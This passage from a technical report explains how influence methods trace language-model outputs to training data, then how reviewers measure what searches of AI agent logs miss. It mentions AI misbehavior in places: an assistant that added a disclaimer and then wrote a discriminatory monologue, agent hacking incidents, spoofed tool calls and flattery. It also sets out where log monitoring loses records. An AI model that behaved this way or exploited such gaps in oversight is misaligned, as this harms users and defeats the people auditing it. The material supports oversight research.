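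Correcting for the Hessian can reverse a ranking. For example, a model with two parameters might have a query gradient of (1, 1) and a Hessian with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Example A has the gradient (10, 0) and example B has (0, 2). Without the correction, each example's score is the dot product of its gradient with the query gradient, which is 10 for A and 2 for B. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ divides the first entry of each gradient by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so A's gradient becomes (1, 0) and B's stays the same. The corrected scores are 1 for A and 2 for B.

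The 10 in the Hessian means the average loss rises steeply when the first parameter moves, so even A's large gradient can shift that parameter only a little. With 1,000 training examples, removing A would raise the query loss by about 0.001, and removing B by about 0.002.

### Making the calculation feasible

For a model with seven billion parameters, each gradient has seven billion entries and the Hessian has 49 quintillion. No developer can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it.

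The crudest solution is to ignore the Hessian and rank by the plain products, which would put A first in the example above. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is better. It approximates a linear layer's part of the Hessian with two small tables, because each token's contribution to the gradient is a product of two lists, one from the layer's inputs and one from its outputs. K-FAC uses one table for each list. For a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the two tables have about 10 million entries in total, compared with about 5.6 trillion in the full table. A refinement called EK-FAC makes another pass over the training data to correct the scale of the estimate.

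EK-FAC is slow to query because it normally recomputes the training gradients for every new batch of queries. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for a single prompt with a one-billion-parameter model (*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*). At that rate, scoring the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2 32B's training data would take more than three and a half years on the same GPUs.

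A *gradient index* avoids this repetition. The developer computes each training gradient once, compresses it and stores it. TRAK, from 2023, compresses by *random projection*, which multiplies the gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. Products between the short lists are close to products between the full ones. LoGra and TrackStar, both from 2024, treat each layer's gradient as a grid and shrink it from both sides, so they need much smaller random tables. Shrinking each side eightfold reduces the GPT-2 layer's gradient from 2.4 million numbers to 36,864. The software then estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients as

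*H* ≈ *G*ᵀ*G* + λ*I*,

where each row of *G* is one training example's gradient. The damping term λ*I* adds a small number to every diagonal entry so that the table has an inverse.

These indexes are still very large. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index built with LoGra for 232,585 passages of 512 tokens each took up 575 GiB, or roughly 2.5 MiB per passage. Loading the index accounted for 96% of query time.

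LoRIF, Li and colleagues' own method, compresses gradients further. It approximates each shrunken grid by the product of one column and one row, so a grid of 384 by 96 needs only 480 numbers. It also keeps only the main directions of the Hessian. Both steps lose information. On GPT-2 small, a single column and row preserve only 30% to 38% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries). But the space saved allows a much larger grid to begin with, and Li and colleagues found that this usually more than makes up for the loss.

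LoGra and LoRIF were also compared on OLMo-3-7B, using indexes of 2.2 million of the examples its developers used for fine-tuning. The LoGra index took up 1,639 GiB and processed 1,000 queries in 13 minutes. The smallest LoRIF index took up 81 GiB and processed them in 36 seconds, but scored slightly lower on a test of influence. A 647 GiB LoRIF index took about eight minutes and scored 1.8 times as high as the LoGra index on that test.

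Building any of these indexes took around 70 hours on one GPU, even with each example cut to 1,024 tokens. At the same rate, 3.2 billion pretraining documents would take about 11 years on one GPU, or four days on a thousand. Even the smallest kind of index would fill about 126 terabytes. A large developer could afford this, but Li and colleagues have tested LoRIF only on fine-tuning data at this model size, and they leave validation at pretraining scale to future work.

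### Three ways to test a ranking

Researchers can test an influence method by checking whether it finds training examples they already consider relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they label the training sentences that state it, then count how many the method ranks near the top.

The *tail-patch* test measures how the top-ranked examples affect the model. Researchers train the finished model on those examples for one more step and record how much the probability of the output rises. The test is quick enough to use on large models.

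The third test is to retrain the model without the top-ranked examples and see how much worse it does on the query. This comes closest to answering the original question but takes a lot of computation, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar.

A variant called the *linear datamodeling score* tests the scores of all the examples, including those far down the ranking. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, and for each subset they add up the influence scores of the examples it contains. They then measure the rank correlation between these totals and how well the retrained models do on the query. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores predicted the order perfectly, and 0 would mean they were useless. Li and colleagues used 100 random halves of GPT-2 small's training data and trained five models on each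 half:

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Plain gradient products | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

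The plain products use an index the same size as LoGra's but predict almost nothing, so the Hessian matters in practice as well as in the two-parameter example. Even EK-FAC's correlation is only moderate.

The three tests can favour different methods. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state a given fact. But the paper it refers to, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), also reports that TrackStar did best on the tail-patch test. One training step on TrackStar's top-ranked example raised the probability of the right answer by 1.90% on average, compared with 0.81% for BM25's. TrackStar's examples even did better than the labelled sentences that state the fact.

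A training example can state a fact and still have little influence on the model's answer. If thousands of training sentences name Paris as the capital of France, each counts as a correct find. But training on one of them again barely changes an answer the model already gives with confidence, and retraining without one changes little because the rest remain. Consistent with this, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that tail-patch scores were higher for facts the model got wrong.

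Tail-patch results can also differ from retraining results. In the two-parameter example, one small training step on A lowers the query loss five times as much as the same step on B. Removing B and retraining nevertheless has a larger effect than removing A, because full retraining accounts for the other training examples and a single step doesn't. Still, Li and colleagues found that gradient methods that did well on one test generally did well on the other, at least for GPT-2 small. The tail-patch test may be unfair to methods that don't use gradients, since the test itself uses a gradient step.

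Li and colleagues also ran leave-one-out retraining on a small set of 1,024 passages. They removed 50 of the passages, one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. Influence scores with correlations at this level can help a reviewer decide which examples to examine first, but they can't establish that any particular example caused the output.

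### A controlled evaluation

A training sentence that states a fact may not be where the model learned it. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore first checked that the model had learned from the examples they were looking for. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one small model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

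Each query consisted of a correct sentence and an incorrect one that differed as little as possible. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the target pattern or fact, for the best influence method in each case:

| Target | Correct and incorrect versions | Best influence method | BM25 |
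|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |

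BM25 probably gets a perfect result because the two sentences about the boy differ only in "himself" and "herself". Subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves only the contribution of those words, so sentences containing "himself" rank highest. For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the contribution of "France" and "Germany", so BM25 rates a sentence that mentions France alone about as highly as one that mentions both France and Paris.

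Many of the sentences counted as misses for the influence methods were still useful evidence. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

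K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the researchers used only one random seed, so the percentages could be quite different for a commercial model.

The subtraction also mattered, because ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative. A reviewer who wants to know why a model flattered a user could write a blunt version of the same reply and rank the training examples by the difference in their influence on the two replies. This should remove much of the influence that both replies share, such as that of examples on the same topic.

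### Influence compared with similarity

To see whether influential examples also look relevant, Li and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the top-ranked example for each of 1,000 queries to OLMo-3-7B, on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). They compared the ratings with tail-patch scores:

| Method | Relevance (1 to 5) | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 2.83 | 0.144% |
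| LoGra | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

A reviewer who only read the examples would prefer those from the similarity search to LoGra's, but training on LoGra's examples changed the output's probability almost four times as much. The tail-patch test is biased towards gradient methods, which may explain part of this gap.

Anders and colleagues had EK-FAC and BM25 each rank the same 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts. On OLMo2-1B, the two methods' top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average, ranging from no overlap for some prompts to almost complete overlap for others. The average is far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance, but a reviewer who used only one method would still miss most of what the other found. Without the Hessian, the overlap fell to 1%.

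They suggest using BM25 to choose candidates and EK-FAC to rank them, as in the cascades used for logs. This would save much computation but, judging by their own figures, would miss many of the documents EK-FAC ranks highest. Only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were among BM25's top 1,000, so a filter that kept 1,000 documents would lose 72 of the 100. Keeping 20,000 documents, a fifth of the collection, would still lose about 35.

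A safety reviewer may most need the influential examples that share no vocabulary with the query. Li and colleagues looked for such cases in OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data. In one example, a user asked for a discriminatory monologue framed as a record of a fictional future. The assistant considered the safety concerns, added a disclaimer and wrote the monologue. Both LoRIF and LoGra ranked this example first for many queries on other sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case about negligence. A search by representation similarity did not retrieve it for those queries.

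Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. This is plausible, and a developer could test it by replacing the response with a refusal and training again, but Li and colleagues did not report such a test. Another possible explanation is that the example has an unusually large gradient, which can make it score highly for many queries whatever they are about. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that such "globally" influential examples are often outliers or have the wrong label. Scaling the gradients to equal length makes these high scores less likely, but it also moves short fragments, like the one about Buenos Aires, up the ranking.

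### Scoring single tokens

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) investigated why influence methods fail to find documents that plainly contain the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. Earlier training could not have taught the model these facts, so the researchers knew exactly which documents did.

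With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the query and the documents.

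Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way these methods combine tokens. A document's gradient is an average over all its tokens, but usually only a few tokens state the fact, so the rest dilute their effect. The usual loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. By the end of training, the model may assign a probability near 1 to the token that states the fact, and that token then contributes almost nothing to the document's score.

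The researchers computed gradients from the negative log-odds, −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which removes the factor 1 − *p*. They also scored each token separately and averaged only the highest scores in each document. In one test with plain gradient products, the standard approach found 1% of the right documents. Averaging the ten highest token scores raised this to 30%, using the log-odds loss alone raised it to 35%, and combining the two raised it to 100%. Across the benchmark, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

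They then tested the changes on an older collection of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by standard TRAK reduced the model's accuracy by 8%, while removing those ranked highest using TRAK with the new loss reduced it by 40%. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Most of the improvement came from the new loss. Averaging only the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points, and sometimes made it smaller.

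The new loss looks like the safer of the two changes to adopt, because the best number of tokens to keep varies with the task and a reviewer investigating a real incident has no known answers to help choose it. The study also covered only single-token answers, so it's unclear how well either change would work on long reasoning or an agent's whole run.

### Objections and replies

The derivation assumes that training stopped exactly at a minimum and that the change in weight is tiny. Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train neural networks until they converge, and that the formula is not valid where the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, as it can be. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes the result. In the two-parameter example, a common rule sets λ to a tenth of the average curvature, which is 0.55, and B still ranks first. With any λ above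 1.25, A ranks first again. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives the best theoretical reply. It starts from a method that follows a change in the data through the steps of training, and shows that influence functions are the limit of that method, without restrictive assumptions about the shape of the loss. This makes it less surprising that the scores have some value for real networks. Measuring how much value they have still requires experiments like the retraining tests above, where the correlations were about 0.4 at best.

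Training is also partly random, so the same data can produce different models. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and a related method called TracIn change considerably when the training data is reordered. In one case, an example scored high in a run that used it early and much lower in a run that used it later.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead study how the data affects the whole range of models that training could produce. This can also reveal examples that make results more variable without changing the average. Experimenters can estimate such effects by averaging over many training runs, but the developer of a large model usually has only one. An average also describes the data's typical effect, which helps a developer decide whether to use the data again, while a reviewer investigating an incident needs to know why this particular model did what it did.

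Redundant examples cause a different problem, because most methods score a group by adding up its members' scores. If ten near-identical documents each score 5 and a different kind of document scores 4, the near-identical ones fill the top ten, even though nine of them add almost nothing to the influence of the first.

Tailor and colleagues propose scoring whole sets of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without them. Checking every possible set is impossible, so their method picks one example at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the remaining uncertainty. Once it has picked one copy of an example, the other copies reduce the uncertainty very little, so its list is varied. They also adapted the calculation to work with a fast vector search over compressed gradients, though they did not build the full database. The score has no sign, so a high-scoring example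 may have made the output less likely. A varied list is better for understanding a behaviour, but a developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs to find every copy, because leaving one in could be enough for the model to learn it again.

The hardest objection to answer is that some behaviour has no small set of causes. In the largest removal test by Li and colleagues, removing the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked highest for a query raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by 0.9 on average. Removing the top 1% raised it by 2.9, and removing the top 25% raised it by 13.1. The top 128 passages had a disproportionately large effect, but most of the total effect came from other passages. Some of the rise at 25% came from training for fewer steps on less data. Similarly, when Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out the sentences that supported certain facts,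 accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points.

In such cases, a list of ten examples is misleading even if the scores are accurate. A developer can instead add up the scores by source or type of data to see, for instance, whether one fine-tuning dataset accounts for most of the influence. The developer can then check this by retraining the model without that dataset.

### Choosing a method

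If the output contains a rare name or an unusual phrase, a reviewer should start with a word search, which did better than every influence method on reflexive pronouns. An embedding search is the next choice when the wording may have changed. Neither search needs the model's weights, which an outside investigator may not have.

Influence methods are worth the computation when a reviewer is investigating a behaviour, such as a habit of flattery, and the training examples that produced it may not resemble the output. They are most practical for fine-tuning data, where a few million examples fit in an index. A developer who expects to investigate many outputs should build a LoRIF or LoGra index, because the gradients then need to be computed only once. EK-FAC suits a few important queries over a small collection, because it needs little storage and its scores agreed best with the results of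 retraining in the GPT-2 comparison.

Before deleting data or publicly blaming a dataset, a developer should retrain the model twice, once without the suspected examples and once without the same number of random examples, and compare the results. If retraining the full model would take too long, fine-tuning again from an earlier copy may be enough.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim, even if other methods give negative results. For example, a company accused of training on a particular author's books could report only the method that ranked those books low. An auditor can guard against this by requiring the company to name its methods before running them and to report the results of each.

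## How much is missed for the sake of speed, and how can that be measured?

Anders and colleagues could count what a BM25 filter would have missed only because they also scored all 100,000 documents with EK-FAC. A reviewer who searches 10 million logs in stages has no complete list to check the results against.

### Where a search loses records

A relevant log has to get through every stage of a search before anyone acts on it. Each stage can lose it in a different way, and each loss needs its own check:

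| Stage | How it loses a relevant log | How to measure the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The logging software never captured the log, or the search did not include it | Compare the collection with a separate record of the same events, such as network logs |
| Index | An approximate search never reaches the part of the index that holds the log | Run exact searches for a few hundred queries and compare the results |
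| First filter | The log lacks the words or the score that the filter requires | Read a random sample of the logs the filter rejected |
| Reranker | The log ends up below the cutoff | Read a random sample of the candidates below the cutoff |
| Reader | A model or person reads the log and misjudges it | Have a more careful reader check a random sample of the logs the first reader dismissed |

Logs missing from the collection are the hardest to notice, because no sample of the collection can include them. Anthropic's first search after its hacking incidents most likely failed because the collection was incomplete.

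### What a cascade costs and finds

Suppose 100 of 10 million logs are relevant. A filter that costs $0.00001 per log has 90% recall and passes 2% of the logs to a language model. The model reads these 200,000 logs at $0.01 each and recognises 80% of the relevant ones. The filter passes 90 relevant logs and the model finds 72 of them, so the whole search has a recall of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

The filter costs $100 and the reading costs $2,000. Having the model read all 10 million logs, with the same 80% recall, would cost $100,000 and find 80 relevant logs. The cascade misses eight more relevant logs than this full reading would, but costs about a fiftieth as much.

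An operator with more money can spend it on either stage. The last two columns follow from the invented prices and recall figures in the first two:

| Filter | Reader | Cost | Relevant logs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 2%, 90% recall | $0.01 a log, 80% recall | $2,100 | 72% |
| Passes 10%, 98% recall | $0.01 a log, 80% recall | $10,100 | 78% |
| Passes 2%, 90% recall | $0.03 a log, 95% recall | $6,100 | 86% |
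| None | $0.01 a log, 80% recall | $100,000 | 80% |

In this example, a better reader improves the search more than a looser filter does, and costs less. A cascade with a good reader also finds more than a weaker reader that reads everything. Different prices could change which option is best, so an operator needs to know the recall of each stage before deciding which to improve.

The filter also reduces false alarms. If the reader wrongly flags one irrelevant log in a thousand, it raises about 10,000 false alarms on the full collection but only about 200 on the logs that passed the filter. The real number would probably be higher than 200, because harmless logs that pass a filter tend to resemble harmful ones.

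Multiplying the two recall figures is correct only if the reader's figure comes from logs that passed the filter. Developers often test both stages on the same labelled set instead. If the filter finds 90 of 100 relevant logs in that set and the reader finds 80 of the same 100, the cascade could find between 70 and 80. It finds 80 if the reader would also have missed all ten logs the filter missed, perhaps because both miss the same euphemisms, and 70 if the two stages have no misses in common. Testing the cascade as a whole avoids the problem.

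### Speed and recall in vector indexes

For approximate vector indexes, recall usually means the share of the truly nearest vectors that the index returns (*neighbour recall*), not the share of relevant logs it finds. If the 1,000 nearest vectors include 60 of the 100 relevant logs, an index with 95% neighbour recall will return about 57 of them. An exact search for the nearest 1,000 would also miss the other 40, because the embedding placed them too far from the query.

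*Filtered Vector Search in a Disaggregated Lakehouse* (2026) reports that searching one cluster found 83% of the ten nearest vectors on average. This share, called recall, rose with the number of clusters searched. Searching ten clusters found nearly all of the nearest vectors but took longer.

Finding the last few percent of nearest vectors can be slow or impossible. In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026) tested five kinds of index on six collections of up to 1.28 million vectors, looking for settings that returned at least 95% of the 100 nearest. Annoy, which sorts vectors into random trees, reached this target on only one collection. HNSW failed on Gist, a set of a million image vectors, though two indexes that compress vectors succeeded there. One of these, SymphonyQG, returned almost none of the true neighbours on a text collection with 3,072 numbers per vector. When the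 target rose to 99%, HNSW failed on a second collection. These failures apply to the settings tested. For HNSW, the longest candidate list was 256, and a longer one might have reached the target, but more slowly.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis argue that developers should worry less about neighbour recall, because an index may miss a true neighbour but return another vector that is almost as close. They prefer a measure that compares distances, on which an index scores about 0.95 if its results are on average 5% further away than the true neighbours. On one image collection, HNSW could handle ten times as many queries per second with a target of 0.95 on this measure as with a target of 0.95 recall.

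They also replaced up to 60% of the true neighbours with the next closest vectors, and found that this hardly changed the accuracy of image labels or the quality of a language model's answers. This is encouraging for an overseer who wants one typical example of a behaviour, but not for one who needs every case, because a similar log can't replace the one that records a break-in. The experiment also used the best possible substitutes, whereas a real index may skip a whole region of the collection.

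Average recall can hide queries that went badly. Suppose one index returns 90% of the true neighbours for every query, while another returns all of them for nine queries in ten and none for the tenth. Both average 90%, but an investigator using the second could miss every true neighbour. *Towards Robustness* (2025) proposes reporting the share of queries whose recall is above a chosen floor. In a spot check for *Filtered Vector Search in a Disaggregated Lakehouse*, average recall was about 97% and no query fell below 90%. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) aims to guarantee recall for each query.

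Loss of neighbour recall is the easiest loss in the search to measure, because it requires no human judgement. The operator runs some queries through both the approximate index and an exact search, then counts how many of the exact search's results the index missed. With the two million vectors from the hacking evaluation, 200 exact searches would take about a trillion multiplications, which is a small job for a modern server.

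### How metadata filters change recall

Reviewers often restrict a vector search by metadata, for example to one model's runs in July. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Shi, Cai and Zheng, 2025) sorts the methods by whether they apply the restriction before, during or after the search.

Searching before applying a restriction can leave too few results. Suppose the index returns the 200 nearest logs and only 1% of all logs meet the restriction. If the restriction is unrelated to the query, about two of the 200 will meet it, even if the collection holds thousands of eligible logs. The software can repeat the search with a longer list until it has enough, but this takes time and may reach a limit.

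If logs are filtered first and most of a vector's neighbours are ineligible, a search through a graph index such as HNSW may stop before it reaches the eligible logs further away.

*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) measured how restricting a search to eligible records affects recall in three widely used systems. The restrictions admitted between 50% and 0.03% of the records. Recall generally fell as the restrictions tightened, whether the system filtered before or after searching. It fell least in Milvus, partly because Milvus can switch to an exact search when few records are eligible. Pgvector, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, often chose an approximate search even when an exact one would have taken about as long and found everything. Under tight restrictions, cluster indexes sometimes did better than HNSW,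 which usually outperforms them.

Search methods can look better in tests with looser restrictions on which records are eligible. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) found that most methods performed about as well when 20% of records were eligible as when 80% were, though some did much worse at 20%. An investigator looking at one agent's runs on one day may be searching far less than 20% of the collection.

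Amanbayev and colleagues filtered by film ratings and vote counts, which were almost unrelated to the meaning of the texts. Log metadata, however, is often related to the content of the log. If a reviewer searches for low-scoring runs that resemble a successful attack, most of the nearest logs may be high-scoring runs, so fewer will pass the filter than if score and content were unrelated.

When few records are eligible, the reviewer should ask for an exact search. Comparing a query with 5,000 eligible vectors of 2,560 numbers each takes only about 13 million multiplications, so an approximate search would save almost no time.

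### What lawyers learned about missed documents

Lawyers faced this problem before AI developers did. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for everything relevant to a claim, and a missed document can change the outcome.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) examines a search of about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages, for the defence of a corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into word searches. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for unlimited revisions, and each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

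To estimate what the searches had missed, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these without knowing whether they were looking at samples or search results. Across the 40 requests measured, average precision was 79% but average recall was only 20%. The 20% is a maximum, because the researchers did not sample the rest of the collection, which may have contained more relevant documents.

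Recall was also low when lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, so the paralegals were not the main problem. The lawyers' average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Blair and Maron attribute the low recall to the need to guess which words appeared in the relevant documents. The lawyers could not tell how much they were missing, because they saw only the documents the search returned, and about four in five of those were relevant.

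Embeddings and language models are now much better at matching text that is worded differently, so the 20% figure can't be used to estimate the recall of a current system. But someone reviewing AI logs also sees only what the search returns, so high precision could mislead them in the same way.

Legal teams later adopted *technology-assisted review*, in which software learns from reviewers' judgements and chooses which documents they read next. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises the idea that this software needs validation but keyword searches and manual review do not. If a keyword search keeps 60% of the relevant documents and the software then finds 90% of those, the whole process finds 54%, although a test of the software alone would show 90%. A log search has the same weakness if a developer validates its language-model scanner but not the metadata filter that chose the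 logs.

### Sampling what the search left out

A reviewer who reads only the found logs, even all of them, cannot know for certain how many relevant logs were missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections in which the found logs are identical. None of the remaining logs is relevant in the first collection, and all of them are in the second. The reviewer sees the same logs in both cases, so any guaranteed limit on the misses has to allow for every remaining log being relevant.

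The solution is an *elusion sample*, a random sample of the logs that the search left out. If a share η of those logs is relevant, the chance that *n* random logs include no relevant one is

(1 − η)^*n*.

This chance is 5% when η is about 3/*n*. A reviewer who reads *n* logs and finds none relevant can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3/*n* of the unread logs are relevant. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

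Suppose a search of a million logs selects 20,000 for review, and reviewers find 90 relevant ones among them. They then read 3,000 of the other 980,000 and find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unread logs could be relevant, which is about 980 logs. With 90 found and 980 possibly missed, recall could be as low as 8%.

More reading helps, but slowly. To rule out more than ten misses, the rule of three requires a clean sample of about 294,000 logs. The rule is too cautious when the sample is a large part of the collection, because each log read leaves fewer places for misses to hide. The exact calculation for a sample without repeats gives about 234,000:

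| Logs read, none relevant | Reading time at two minutes a log | Most misses at 95% confidence | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 hours | about 980 | 8% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 96 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 3,300 hours | 27 | 77% |
| 234,000 | 7,800 hours | 10 | 90% |

Choosing logs more cleverly can't remove most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of logs for any method that makes no assumptions about where the misses are, even one that chooses each log based on the previous ones. When there are no misses, a method that may be wrong 5% of the time in each direction needs at least 80,000 logs on average to rule out more than ten.

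For a given sample size, the number of misses that sampling can't rule out grows with the collection. In Anthropic's wider search, the first stage rejected about 472 million transcripts. Even if a random sample of 100,000 of them had contained no misses, there could still have been about 14,000 among the rejected transcripts. At that scale, sampling can show that a behaviour is not common, but it can't show that there were only four cases.

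These calculations also assume that the person or model reading the sample makes no mistakes. If a reader who catches only 80% of relevant logs finds none in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound on misses rises from 980 to about 1,200. A language model reading the sample may overlook the same disguised cases as the filter, so the true number could be higher still. Mixing the sampled logs with flagged ones, as Blair and Maron did with documents, at least prevents a human reader from expecting to find nothing.

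As with the refusal scanner, a developer who uses a sample to improve a filter needs a new sample to measure the improved filter's recall. They also need a new sample after using one to choose the best of several filters, unless they list the filters beforehand and read more records. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that it takes 299 clean labels to show that at most 1% of a filter's rejected records are relevant, or 528 per filter when there are ten.

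### Known and planted cases

Another way to test a search is to check whether it finds cases that the reviewer already knows about. This measures recall directly and needs far less reading. If a search with recall *r* meets *n* known cases, it finds all of them with probability *r*ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest recall consistent with a perfect result:

| Known cases, all found | Lowest recall at 95% confidence |
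|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single failure makes a large difference. Finding 13 of 14 lowers the limit from 81% to about 70%.

These figures hold only if the known cases are a random sample of all the relevant ones, which they rarely are. Known cases usually come from earlier searches, so they tend to be easy to find. If investigators found four incidents by searching for "pypi", any later search that includes this word will find all four again, even if it misses every incident with different wording. Anthropic's wider search found its four known incidents again, but they came from earlier searches, so even the limit of 47% doesn't apply.

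An operator can get more test cases by writing or generating logs that show the behaviour and planting them in the collection under secret labels. It then runs the search as usual. Because it knows where each planted log is, it can see which stage lost it. If the filter dropped 15 of 59 and the reader dropped two, the filter needs attention first.

Planted logs test a search only on the kinds of misbehavior their writer thought of. A search that finds 59 of 59 planted logs probably has recall above 95% for similar logs, but a real agent may misbehave in other ways. Planted logs may also be shorter or more blatant than real ones. They are most informative when the search misses them, because a search that misses obvious cases is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

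### Deciding when to stop

Reviewers who work down a ranked list have to decide when to stop. A long run of irrelevant logs can mislead them, because it may mean either that no relevant logs are left or that the ranker has put the rest at the bottom.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes simple stopping rules from legal practice. One is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the workload predictable but doesn't adjust for the number of relevant documents. Another is to stop after reading 2,399 + 1.2*R* documents, where *R* is the number of relevant ones found so far. A review that had found 90 relevant documents would stop at 2,507, whether the collection held 100,000 documents or 100 million.

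The number 2,399 comes from early work with elusion samples. A sample of that size estimates a share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. But 2% of 980,000 unread logs is 19,600 logs, more than 200 times the number found in the example above. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that describing samples by their margin of error makes them seem more precise than they are, and wrongly implies that they can measure recall equally well.

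A better rule uses a random sample of relevant documents as a test. Reviewers read random documents until they have enough relevant ones, set those aside, and then start the ranked review. They stop when the ranked review has reached enough of the documents they set aside. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) shows that 14 are enough for 95% confidence of at least 80% recall if the review reaches all 14. With 22, it can stop with one still missing, and with 30 it can stop with two missing. A larger sample takes more reading at the start but usually lets the ranked review finish sooner.

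Whether random sampling is practical depends on how common relevant transcripts are. If 7% are relevant, as with the spoofed tool calls in the Hugging Face investigation, reading about 200 at random should produce 14 relevant ones. If one in 10,000 is relevant, finding 14 would mean reading about 140,000.

Software can also learn when to stop a review. In *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, Bin-Hezam (2025) trained a model that can aim for different levels of recall, and reported that it compared well with earlier methods on six collections of medical, legal and news documents. A stopping rule learned from past reviews works only if new reviews resemble them, so it is better suited to reducing routine reading than to certifying that an incident search is complete.

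Reviewers have to choose any stopping rule before they see the results. Suppose a team checks a fresh sample every day and stops as soon as one looks clean. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad search, the chance that at least one of ten checks will pass it is about 40%.

### Sampling for rare events

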